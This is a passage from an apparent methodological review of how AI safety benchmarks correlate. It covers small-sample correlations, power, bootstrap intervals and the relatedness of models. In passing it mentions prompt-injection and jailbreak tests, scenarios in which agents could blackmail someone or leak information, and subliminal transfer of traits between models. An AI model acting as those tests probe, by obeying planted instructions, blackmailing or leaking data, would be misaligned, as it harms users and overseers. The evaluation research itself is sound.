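Suppose a model passes seven of ten items on a sycophancy test and seven of ten on an honesty test. In one scenario, its failures on both tests occur when the user sounds upset. In another, its sycophancy failures occur when the user is upset and its honesty failures occur when the user is calm. Within the model, the two behaviours are positively related in the first scenario and negatively related in the second. If the totals for models and items are the same in both scenarios, the item response model produces identical trait values, because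 its input doesn't include which items on one test correspond to which items on the other.

The statistical model also assumes that a test-taker's answers are independent of one another once the trait and the difficulties are known, so it cannot estimate any remaining link between particular answers from one AI model. Studying that link requires correlating paired scores within the same AI model.

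### What the intervals generalise to

The intervals around ΔAUC are narrow. For safety concepts, the estimate is 0.0323 and the interval runs from 0.0319 to 0.0326, about 1 per cent either side. The interval around BBQ's relabelling statistic extends more than 50 per cent either side. The two statistics measure different quantities, and their intervals also account for different sources of variation.

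Desai and colleagues computed the interval for ΔAUC by resampling items and keeping the 53 models fixed. The interval therefore reflects how ΔAUC might have varied if the benchmarks had contained other questions of the same kind. It supports the claim that the safety figure is higher than the capability figure for these 53 models, but not for a new set of models. Adding more questions would narrow the interval, but we would learn nothing more about other models.

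The correlations and the relabelling statistics use the cluster bootstrap over model families. The resulting interval shows how the estimates might vary with a different selection of families from the same broad population, on the same benchmarks. It is wider than an interval from resampling questions because there are only 31 families but thousands of questions. It is the relevant interval for an evaluator who wants to know whether BBQ accuracy will also track reasoning in models outside the sample.

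The width of the interval depends on what counts as a family. In the list of models, Qwen 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 count as four families, and OpenAI's seven models count as six. The 53 models come from only 15 developers, so resampling whole developers instead of families would probably give wider intervals. Resampling families also doesn't correct for errors that models share because they learned from overlapping data.

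Neither interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks. Ethics and summarisation have two benchmarks each, so the agreement within each area comes from a single pair, however many models or items are used. To generalise to other tests of ethics, an analyst would have to treat the benchmarks as a sample too, and a sample of two provides very little information.

Desai and colleagues also tested whether their results generalise across release dates. They recomputed nine main results separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later. Eight held up in both halves. The ninth, for OR-Bench, still favoured the benchmark's own label in both halves, but the intervals now included zero. The gap in agreement between capability and safety concepts grew from 0.21 among the older models to 0.38 among the newer ones, and the advantage of shared judging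 over shared concept grew from 0.43 to 0.84. BBQ's relabelling statistic was 0.12 in the older half and 0.18 in the newer.

The findings are therefore not an artifact of weak early models. However, the two halves are not independent replications, because they share many developers and use the same benchmarks and labels.

### Weak agreement in constructs with several dimensions

Desai and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude from the low correlations among safety benchmarks that most of them are bad tests, because a construct may have several parts that need not be correlated. Their example is the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up ratings of five signs, including heart rate and breathing, and would be useful even if the five were uncorrelated.

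The two privacy benchmarks in the set measure different things. ConfAIde asks models how sensitive different kinds of information are and compares their answers with people's ratings. PersonalInfoLeak tries to get models to disclose e-mail addresses. A model could judge sensitivity well and still leak addresses it memorised in training, and few people would say that either test had failed to measure privacy. The one-parameter model assumes a single dimension, so it will show poor agreement for any benchmark or group of benchmarks that deliberately covers several.

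Strong agreement between benchmarks should be read with the same caution, since capability or a shared format can produce it. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. A test that produced random numbers would have a correlation of about zero.

How well an evaluator can check a benchmark depends on how precisely its creators have described the construct. Desai and colleagues ask creators to state the construct's scope and boundaries. If the creators of a privacy test specify that it covers the disclosure of memorised personal data, another evaluator can write a second test of that narrower property in a different format. Weak agreement between the two tests, with capability held constant, would then be much harder to attribute to their measuring different dimensions of privacy.

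## A safety trade-off seen in 7 models and absent in 18

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software tools, for example by sending e-mail or running commands on a computer. Agents have separate safety benchmarks, but some models cannot use tools reliably enough to finish them, which leaves few models for correlating their scores. Desai and colleagues used 53 models, while two comparisons from 2026 had at most 12 and 22. With so few models, a large correlation can easily arise by chance.

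Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four agent benchmarks. They measured agreement between the benchmarks with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every benchmark ranks the models in the same order and near 0 if high ranks on some benchmarks cancel low ranks on others. W was 0.10. Four unrelated rankings give 0.25 on average, so these four agreed no better than chance. One of the four, InjecAgent, plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. It barely ranked the models, because ten of the twelve resisted all 50 attacks and an eleventh resisted 49.

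In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) extended the check to as many as 22 models, released in 2024 and 2025 by nine developers. They wanted to know whether someone choosing a model for an agent could use one benchmark's score in place of another's.

### From seven models to eighteen

The main comparison uses two benchmarks. R-Judge contains 571 records of what an agent did, 301 of them unsafe, and the model under test labels each record safe or unsafe. Specificity is the share of the 270 safe records that the model labels correctly. In AgentHarm, the model acts as the agent on 44 harmful multi-step tasks. A judge model checks what share of each task's criteria the agent met, and the safety score is one minus the average share.

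Across 18 models with scores on both benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of +0.02 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety. Across the first seven models, the correlation had been −0.64, which seemed plausible because a model cautious enough to refuse harmful tasks might also see danger in harmless records.

The statistician William Gosset, who published as "Student", worked out how often unrelated measurements produce correlations of a given size. Student (1908), in *Probable Error of a Correlation Coefficient*, started from a table of the heights and left middle finger lengths of 3,000 criminals. He drew small samples and paired the heights from one sample with the finger lengths from the next, so that any correlation had to be accidental. From the results he guessed a formula, which is exact for normally distributed data. If n pairs of measurements are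 unrelated, the relative frequency of a sample correlation r is proportional to

(1 − r²)^((n − 4)/2)

For seven models the exponent is 1.5, and under the formula the absolute value of r exceeds 0.5 in about 25 per cent of samples and 0.64 in about 12 per cent. For 18 models the exponent is 7, and the absolute value of r exceeds 0.5 in only 3 or 4 per cent of samples. The formula describes Pearson correlations, but rank correlations behave similarly.

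Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew seven models at random from their 18. The correlation was at least 0.5 in absolute value in a quarter of the draws, the share Student's formula gives for unrelated scores. Their first result was therefore unsurprising for a sample of seven models.

The mistake came from having too few models, and more items would not have prevented it. When Wang and colleagues resampled the items in R-Judge and AgentHarm, the models kept nearly the same order, with average rank correlations of 0.97 or more with the original ranking. Each model's score was therefore already precise enough.

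With only 18 models, the correlation of +0.02 is imprecise. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.45 to +0.48 by the standard approximation, which treats the models as independent. The larger set removes the evidence for a trade-off, but it is still compatible with a modest one, such as a correlation of −0.3.

### Leaving out one developer at a time

The 18 models come from eight developers, and OpenAI made six of them. To see how much the correlation depends on any single developer, Wang and colleagues recomputed it eight times, each time leaving out one developer's models. The results ranged from −0.22 to +0.39.

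In the published scores, the two extremes are a correlation of −0.22 without OpenAI's six models and +0.39 without Meta's three Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B labelled almost every record unsafe, so it has the lowest specificity of the 18 models, at 0.04. It also has the highest AgentHarm safety, at 0.89. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.11 on specificity and 0.78 on AgentHarm safety. These two models lower the correlation considerably.

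The 8B model's AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence rather than caution. A failed attempt at a harmful task counts as safe, and this small model often fails to produce usable output when it works with tools. On Wang and colleagues' version of InjecAgent, only 116 of its 300 answers were valid, the fewest of any model. If so, incompetence also explains some of the apparent trade-off.

A leave-one-out range shows how much the result depends on each developer in the sample. Unlike a confidence interval, it doesn't show how the result might differ for developers outside the sample. A narrow range is therefore weak reassurance, because every developer in the sample could share the same peculiarity. A range that crosses zero is more informative, and here it shows that even the sign of the correlation depends on whether the evaluator includes Meta or OpenAI.

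### Specificity, F1 and MMLU

R-Judge's official score is F1, and Wang and colleagues used specificity for the comparison with AgentHarm because F1 ignores part of the model's performance. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Suppose a model answers "unsafe" every time. Its recall is 1 and its precision is the share of unsafe records, 0.527, so

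F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

Five of the 21 models with valid R-Judge results scored below this, although all five could partly distinguish the two kinds of record. Always giving the same answer yields a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) of only 0.5.

Whether R-Judge looks like a capability test also depends on the choice of score. Specificity correlated with MMLU at 0.85 among the first nine models but at only 0.16 among 20 models, with a range of 0.04 to 0.32 when any one developer was left out. Across the same 20 models, balanced accuracy correlated with MMLU at 0.71, with a leave-one-out range of 0.66 to 0.82, and F1 at 0.76. Unlike specificity, balanced accuracy and F1 give credit for catching unsafe records, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

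The small sample alone does not explain the drop from 0.85 to 0.16. By Student's formula, if the two measures were unrelated, nine models would produce a correlation of 0.85 or more in either direction only about four times in a thousand. But the nine were the first models that Wang and colleagues ran, not a random draw from the 20, so they may have been unusually alike or unusually spread out. At some stage Wang and colleagues also replaced the MMLU scores that developers reported with their own measurements, which may have contributed to the drop.

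### AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks

The correlation between AgentHarm safety and jailbreak safety held up better. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. Wang and colleagues wrapped each of 50 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT test in three published jailbreak templates and scored how safely the models responded. Across 19 models, the partial correlation was +0.72 controlling for capability, which they measured as the average of standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

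They tested this correlation in two ways. They removed the effect of capability and shuffled what was left of the jailbreak scores among the models 99,999 times. Only about 5 shuffles in 10,000 gave a correlation as large. Shuffling treats the models as interchangeable, but models from the same developer resemble each other, so they also ran a cluster bootstrap over the eight developers, which were few enough to work through every possible draw. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97, so the correlation is probably positive but could be weak or nearly perfect.

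Both tests score whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so a correlation between them is evidence of convergent validity only for that fairly narrow construct. Wang and colleagues say it is not evidence of general safety. Both tests also rely on judge models from OpenAI, which could add a method effect. When Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by a Gemini model, the partial correlation was 0.67, so the OpenAI judge is unlikely to explain much of the correlation. The refusal rate also doesn't credit a model for failing at a harmful task, which makes incompetence a less likely explanation.

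Two models with jailbreak scores, Command-R and Qwen-2.5-7B, had no usable AgentHarm result. Wang and colleagues tried every pair of AgentHarm scores the two could have received, in steps of 0.01, and the partial correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78. The developer bootstrap was less stable, and its interval would run from −0.22 to +0.90 if both models had scored 0.90. The +0.72 correlation therefore holds for models that can complete AgentHarm, but it might not hold for weak models that cannot.

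The test's difficulty also mattered. With only one of the three templates, 11 of the 22 models refused every request and so tied for the top score, and the partial correlation was only 0.50. The other two templates separated the tied models. Two metrics of the same construct can agree poorly because one is so easy that many models get the same score.

### Power and null results

Wang and colleagues also compared the safety scores with success on τ²-bench, in which an agent handles 40 retail tasks in conversation with a simulated customer. Capability correlated with task success at 0.60. Once they controlled for capability, the partial correlations between task success and the three main safety scores were −0.09 (R-Judge specificity), +0.16 (InjecAgent) and −0.23 (AgentHarm), none of them statistically significant.

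The lack of a significant correlation in the 18 models can't support a claim of discriminant validity, meaning that the safety benchmarks do not measure skill at ordinary tasks, because the study had little chance of detecting a correlation even if one existed. With 18 independent models, a correlation is significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if it exceeds about 0.47 in absolute value. If the true correlation is 0.4, most samples of 18 will fall short of that. Using simulation, Wang and colleagues put the statistical power for this case, the probability of detecting a real effect of that size, at about 0.35, so a study of this size would miss the correlation about two times in three.

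The smallest correlation that a study can reliably detect follows from a standard approximation. The inverse hyperbolic tangent of a sample correlation is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3). For 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level, the true correlation ρ must satisfy

artanh(ρ) = (1.96 + 0.84) / √(n − 3)

For n = 18 the right-hand side is 0.72 and ρ is 0.62, which agrees with the figure in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. Detecting a correlation of 0.4 with the same power requires about 47 independent models, and detecting 0.2 requires about 194. An evaluator may not find that many independent models.

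A claim of discriminant validity needs evidence that the correlation is small. The evaluator could define "small" in advance, perhaps as anything between −0.3 and +0.3, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies inside that range. Even with an estimate of exactly zero, this would take more than 40 independent models. The developer-bootstrap intervals for the three partial correlations with task success were −0.62 to +0.41, −0.28 to +0.62 and −0.79 to +0.23. AgentHarm safety could have a strong negative relation to task success, or a weak positive one.

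Campbell and Fiske's test for discriminant validity compares two correlations. Wang and colleagues could run it using a third measure, misalignment safety, which comes from fictional scenarios where an agent has the opportunity to blackmail someone or leak information. It is the share of 100 decisions in which the model does neither. AgentHarm's partial correlation with misalignment safety was +0.13, 0.59 lower than its correlation with jailbreak safety. The interval for this difference was 0.07 to 1.10 when they resampled models and 0.00 to 1.10 when they resampled developers. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is borderline when developers are resampled.

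### Striking pairs tend to shrink

Low power also inflates the correlations that reach significance. If the true correlation is 0.4 and only estimates above 0.47 are significant, every significant estimate is too high. Researchers who follow up the largest correlation in a table introduce a similar bias, because the largest is probably due partly to luck.

Li and colleagues compared six pairs of benchmarks. The strongest relation was a rank correlation of −0.53 between susceptibility to planted instructions on AgentDojo and a tendency to break rules in pursuit of a target on ODCV-Bench. Its p-value was 0.016, which would be significant for a single planned test. But if all six pairs were unrelated and the tests independent, at least one would have a p-value this low about 9 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, which lowered the threshold for the strongest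 pair to 0.05/6, or about 0.008. The correlation was not significant after this correction.

Wang and colleagues recomputed several of their early correlations after adding models.

| Correlation between | Fewer models | More models |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7) | +0.02 (18) |
| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | +0.85 (9) | +0.16 (20) |
| R-Judge specificity and misalignment safety, controlling for capability | +0.41 (18) | +0.23 (25) |
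| Capability and misalignment safety | −0.44 (21) | −0.16 (40) |
| Capability and jailbreak safety | +0.08 (21) | +0.34 (41) |

The four figures that started out large all moved towards zero, and the one that started near zero moved away from it. We would expect this if the early figures contained a lot of noise and the large ones were large partly because of it.

### Forty models from twelve developers

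The last two rows of the table come from an expansion in July 2026. The jailbreak and misalignment tests do not require a model to use tools, so Wang and colleagues could run them on newer models without repeating the agent benchmarks. The expanded data has jailbreak scores for 41 models from 12 developers and misalignment scores for 40 models.

In the original result, more capable models behaved worse in the misalignment scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. Among the first six models the team added, the correlation was +0.54. Before collecting results for the next group, the team wrote down a prediction that the correlation across all the models combined would lie between −0.20 and +0.25, and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The combined correlation was −0.16, inside the predicted range, but its interval ran from −0.54 to +0.22 and so included −0.44. The team treats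 the prediction as only partly borne out and notes that nobody outside the team can verify when it was written.

The correlation was −0.44 in the original models and −0.16 in the larger set, but that difference alone is not enough to conclude that the relation is different in newer models. Wang and colleagues estimated the change directly, accounting for the overlap between the two sets, and got +0.27, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.78. The relation may have stayed the same, weakened or reversed. They also checked whether the mix of developers was responsible by drawing sets of 21 models from the larger pool, with the same number from each developer as before. The median correlation was −0.17, so the mix alone does not reproduce the original −0.44.

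The larger set made it possible to compute the correlation between capability and safety separately for each developer with at least four models. These are still between-model correlations, but within smaller groups.

| Developer | Capability and jailbreak safety | Capability and misalignment safety | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
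| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| Average, weighted by number of models | +0.26 | −0.14 | |

Four to eight models per developer are far too few to show that more capable models are safer at OpenAI and Anthropic and more dangerous at Mistral. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, only one of which exactly reverses a given ranking, so a correlation of −1.00 turns up by chance one time in 24. A perfect correlation of either sign turns up one time in 12. The table contains six correlations from four models each. If all six were independent and due to chance, at least one would be perfect about 40 per cent of the time.

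The averages, which are more informative than the separate rows, are close to zero. Differences between developers were clearer and accounted for a substantial part of the variation in safety that remained among these models after adjusting for capability. At about the same capability score, OpenAI's o3-mini had a misalignment safety of 0.99, xAI's Grok-4.3 had 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 had 0.19. Developer may therefore predict a model's safety better than capability does, and a correlation across all models depends heavily on which developers are in the sample.

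### Four Llama models and 8,800 correlations

In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) asked whether cheap automated benchmarks can stand in for human judgements of chat models. Their analysis included only four models but more than 13,000 conversations. For these conversations, 2,104 paid annotators compared a model's replies with those of GPT-3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, with at least three annotators for each comparison.

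The four models were the 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 Chat. Schaeffer and colleagues chose a single family to cover a range of sizes with as few other differences as possible. All four had the same pre-training on 2 trillion tokens of text and the same kind of fine-tuning, so they differ mainly in size.

Each of the four models received 160 benchmark scores and 55 human scores for different kinds of conversation. The study correlated every benchmark with every human score across the models, producing 8,800 correlations. Most were strongly positive, but human scores for safety and for adversarial harmfulness and dishonesty tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Human scores for language assistance and open question answering were uncorrelated with most benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks can serve as fast and cheap proxies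 for human evaluation, but caution that the small number of models may limit how far this generalises.

Chance alone would produce many strong correlations in a table like this. If a benchmark and a human score were unrelated, their rankings of the four models would match or reverse perfectly one time in 12. Among 8,800 pairs, that is about 730 perfect rank correlations. For Pearson correlations, the exponent in Student's formula is zero when n = 4, so every value from −1 to +1 is equally likely. One unrelated pair in ten would have a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9, which is about 880 pairs in the table.

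The pairs are not independent, since 57 of the 160 benchmark scores are single subjects of MMLU. The actual number of chance results could therefore be far above or below 730, though the average is still 730. Schaeffer and colleagues took some encouragement from finding that every human score was correlated or anticorrelated with at least some benchmarks. With only four models, however, an unrelated human score would on average rank the models in exactly the same or the opposite order as about 13 of the 160 benchmarks.

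Most of the correlations were positive, a strong pattern that chance does not explain. Larger Llama 2 models tend to do better on benchmarks and annotators tend to prefer them, so this one trend in size appears thousands of times in the table. It would also explain the negative correlations for safety if annotators rated the larger models as less safe relative to GPT-3.5. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into harmful answers, or that safety benchmarks are not very good. Data from four models of one family can't show which explanation is right, or rule out a cause particular to how Meta trained Llama 2.

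The number of models also explains why Schaeffer and colleagues found exactly three underlying patterns when they applied singular value decomposition to the table of correlations. A Pearson correlation depends only on how far each score lies from the average, and four such differences always add up to zero, so only three of them can vary freely. Four models can therefore never produce more than three patterns. Schaeffer and colleagues interpret the three as several underlying factors in performance, including a general ability and a safety dimension, but random scores for four models would normally produce three patterns as well.

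They also fitted a linear regression to three of the models, using about 150 benchmark scores to predict the human scores, and tested it on the fourth. The predictions were mostly close. With so many predictors and only three models, infinitely many regressions can fit the data perfectly, so only the test on the fourth model is real evidence. That test is fairly easy when the scores change steadily with size, because the 13 and 34 billion parameter models fall between models used in the fit.

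The study thus supports a prediction about another Llama 2 Chat model of intermediate size. It can't show whether a benchmark predicts people's preferences among same-size models from different developers, which is the comparison a company usually has to make when choosing a chat model.

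## How related language models are, and what that does to a correlation

The calculations of chance and power for 7 or 18 models assume that the models are independent, as if drawn at random from a large population. But a few companies make most of the models that evaluators test, and they build many new models from old ones. Related models tend to get similar scores, so an evaluator learns less from adding a second version of the same model than from adding an unrelated one.

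### How models become related

Language models are most closely related when they share a base model. Pre-training is expensive, so developers do it once and then fine-tune the result into several products, or publish it for others to fine-tune. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 70B with the 90B vision version of Llama 3.2. On exam questions that both models got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time, which is consistent with Meta having built the vision model on a closely related text model.

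Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, can link models from different companies because the two need not share weights. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a fingerprint that scores how similar two models' token predictions are. Distillation raised one Llama-based student's similarity to its teacher by 0.10, although they shared no weights. On the same scale, the similarity between models of different sizes from a single training suite is about 0.46.

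Models also become related through data. Most developers pre-train on text from the public web, so their models can pick up the same mistakes. If that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, models trained on it score higher without being better at what the benchmark tests, a problem known as contamination. Finally, a developer usually applies one post-training recipe to a whole line of models, often with the same judge model grading their answers during training.

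Outsiders can't always see these ties. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, though they know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Model outputs can reveal some undisclosed ties. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by the distribution of a single output token. For 59.5 per cent of 163 models, the model with the most similar distribution came from the same documented family, against 18.4 per cent by chance. But sorting the models into 19 groups by the same fingerprint hardly reproduced the documented families. The method is better at finding a model's close relatives than at separating families, so an evaluator who resamples whole families has to decide where to draw the boundaries.

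### A preference that passes through number sequences

Filtering a teacher's outputs before training a student on them doesn't guarantee that the student is independent of the teacher. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) on what they call subliminal learning, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats. A system message tells the teacher that it loves, say, cats. The teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers, and the experimenters discard every reply that contains anything else. They fine-tune a student on these numbers without the system message. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the teacher's.

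Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required teacher and student to have the same base model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tested this by training a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one training run, but two runs per student on 200,000 of the sequences showed the same gap.

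Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They represent a trait as a direction in a model's activations and add it while the model runs. This made the model better at predicting trait-biased text, most reliably when the same model had written the text. They infer that the numbers carry a trace of the trait that is specific to the teacher's internals, so a student with different internals mostly can't pick it up.

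Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how many directions it can change the model in. In their experiments, transfer peaked at a middle rank, disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, and generally weakened or disappeared when the system message differed between training and testing. Feng and colleagues reply that the peak came from using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. With 25,800 training sequences, a rank-1 student named cats 87 per cent of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3 per cent, but with 500,000 sequences the fully fine-tuned student also acquired a strong preference.

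LoRA is therefore not necessary for a trait to pass between models, though whether one does depends heavily on the training settings. Most of these experiments involve simple preferences, and they don't show how much of the resemblance between commercial models arises this way. They do suggest that related models trained on one another's outputs may share traits that nobody could find by reading the training data.

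### How often models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues measured relatedness on a larger scale by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice exam questions, HELM and one run by Hugging Face. If a model picked its wrong answers at random, it would match another model on a third of the four-option HELM questions that both got wrong. The chance rate is lower on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options.

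| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 0.423 | 0.600 |
| Added if the models share a developer | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Added if they share a base architecture | +0.076 | unknown |

The last two rows come from a regression in which each data point is a pair of models. On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy agree about 40% of the time when both are wrong if they have different developers and architectures, and about 54% of the time if they share both. Most of the agreement beyond chance is therefore present even between models with no documented tie. Agreement also rises with accuracy. On HELM, two models of average accuracy agree about 60% of the time when both are wrong, compared with about 74% for two models that are each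 one standard deviation more accurate.

The regression's standard errors, mostly 0.001 to 0.005, are probably too small because each of the 349 models appears in 348 of the 60,726 pairs.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. These differences correlated at about 0.65 between models. Some of that correlation may come from error in the human ratings, because the same error is subtracted from both models' ratings. If the human ratings contained as much error as the models' ratings, the differences would correlate at 0.5 even if the models' errors were independent.

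Models can also agree on a wrong answer because the question is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. All 37 gave the same wrong answer to one question, and 36 did so on six others. Six of these seven questions had a wrong answer key or more than one correct option. Such questions are rare, but when nearly all models give the same wrong answer, the question may be flawed.

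A few pairs of models hardly share any failures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) had each model answer the hardest GPQA questions five times, then measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases where at least one was wrong. Its four example pairs range from 0.021 to 0.465. This measure is lower than Kim and colleagues' for the same pair because its denominator also includes cases where only one model fails.

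### A similarity score that allows for accuracy

Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a score that allows for this, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It compares the agreement they observe, c_obs, with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, c_exp:

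CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is c_obs. It is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The expected agreement is

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer and k is the number of options. Suppose there are four options and both models give the right answer 70 per cent on average. Independent models would then agree with probability 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is 0.12/0.48, or 0.25. A value of zero means that the models agree no more than independent ones would.

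Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group, so that a common developer could not explain the similarity. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, though the cause is unclear. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, and models with an unusual architecture did not differ enough to break it. Kim and colleagues found the same trend, but partly on the same leaderboard, so the two results are not fully independent.

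### How much agreement remains once difficulty is counted

Both measures adjust for the models' accuracy but not for the difficulty of the questions. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones right, independently within each half. Each model's overall accuracy is 50 per cent, so a baseline computed only from accuracy predicts that they will be both right or both wrong on half the questions. They actually match on 82 per cent. The excess looks like strong dependence between the models, but it comes entirely from the difference in difficulty.

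In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested whether this explains the published results. (Garg is also one of Kim's co-authors.) They used item response theory to predict each answer from the model's ability and the item's difficulty. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the difficulties could also reflect how tempting each wrong option is. They then subtracted the predicted probability from each actual result and correlated the remainders between models.

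With difficulty held constant across items, the remainders were strongly correlated, as in the earlier work. When difficulty could vary, the correlations shrank substantially on both leaderboards, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Much of the excess agreement that Kim and Goel reported therefore depends on a baseline that treats all items as equally hard.

However, Jo and colleagues don't conclude that the models are independent. They had to estimate each question's difficulty from the same models' answers, so a question counts as hard if most of the models miss it, even if they miss it because they all learned the same falsehood from the web. In a second experiment, they fitted the statistical model only to OpenAI's models on HELM. The correlations among these models reduced to noise, even though the models probably share a good deal of architecture and training.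 The correlations reappeared as Jo and colleagues added other developers' models. A sample of closely related models can thus look independent because it includes no less closely related models for comparison.

They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement, so researchers have to decide which causes of agreement count as legitimate before measuring what remains. On the Hugging Face data, a version with two kinds of ability per model produced two clusters that followed developers and model families more closely than question types. They take this as evidence of real dependence, but leave the question open for HELM.

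This dispute matters less for a between-model correlation than it might seem. To a first approximation, a hard question lowers every model's score by the same amount, and adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change a correlation. The same is true of any mistake that all models share. Similarity between models matters only when members of one family are more similar to each other than to the rest of the sample.

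Studies of shared errors usually don't separate the effect of models being related from the effect of some questions being harder. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports that the errors of 17 models that process both images and text correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them, and calculates that the 17 are equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. That figure applies to a vote on a single question. Much of the 0.53 may reflect question difficulty, which drops out when an evaluator correlates the models' average scores, so the same 17 models could count as more than three data points in a between-model correlation.

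Relatedness also varies with the behaviour being measured. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how much they changed each model's response. The rankings for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o mini correlated at 0.44, while correlations between models from different families were close to zero. Similarity measured on exam questions may therefore not hold for sycophancy.

### The effective number of models

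The usual way to express the cost of relatedness is the design effect, the factor by which it increases the variance of an estimate. Suppose a sample consists of families of m models each, and the scores of two models in the same family correlate at ρ, measured against the whole population of models. For an average score, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of models by this factor gives the effective sample size. When ρ = 0, the effective sample size equals the number of models, and when ρ = 1, each family counts as one model.

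In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether each of about 65,000 Linux software packages was relevant to cryptography, and took a majority vote. The number of "yes" votes per package had a variance of 1.17, compared with the 0.38 expected if the votes had been independent. The design effect is therefore about 3.1 and ρ is about 0.52, which makes the five models equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. With ρ at one half, adding more models could never raise that equivalent number above two.

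This ρ includes agreement that doesn't come from shared mistakes. Five perfect models would always vote the same way, so by this calculation they would count as only one model. The figure of 1.6 is therefore a poor guide to how much the models' mistakes overlap, though it illustrates the formula.

For a correlation, the factor is different. Let x and y be two metrics, standardised to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that their correlation is roughly the average of the products xy over the N models. If the metrics are unrelated, each product is zero on average. For two members of the same family, the x scores correlate at ρ_x and the y scores at ρ_y, so their two products correlate at ρ_xρ_y. Adding up these terms gives a variance for the correlation of about 1/N times

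1 + (m − 1)ρ_xρ_y

Using related models makes a correlation less precise only if the relatives resemble each other on both metrics. If they resemble each other in sycophancy but not in bias, the correlation between the two is about as precise as it would be with unrelated models.

For 20 models in four families of five, with ρ at 0.8 for both metrics, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.64 = 3.56, so the 20 models are equivalent to about 5.6 independent ones. The table shows how the correlation needed for significance at the 5 per cent level changes with ρ.

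| ρ for metric x | ρ for metric y | Design effect | Effective models | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.00 | 20 | 0.44 |
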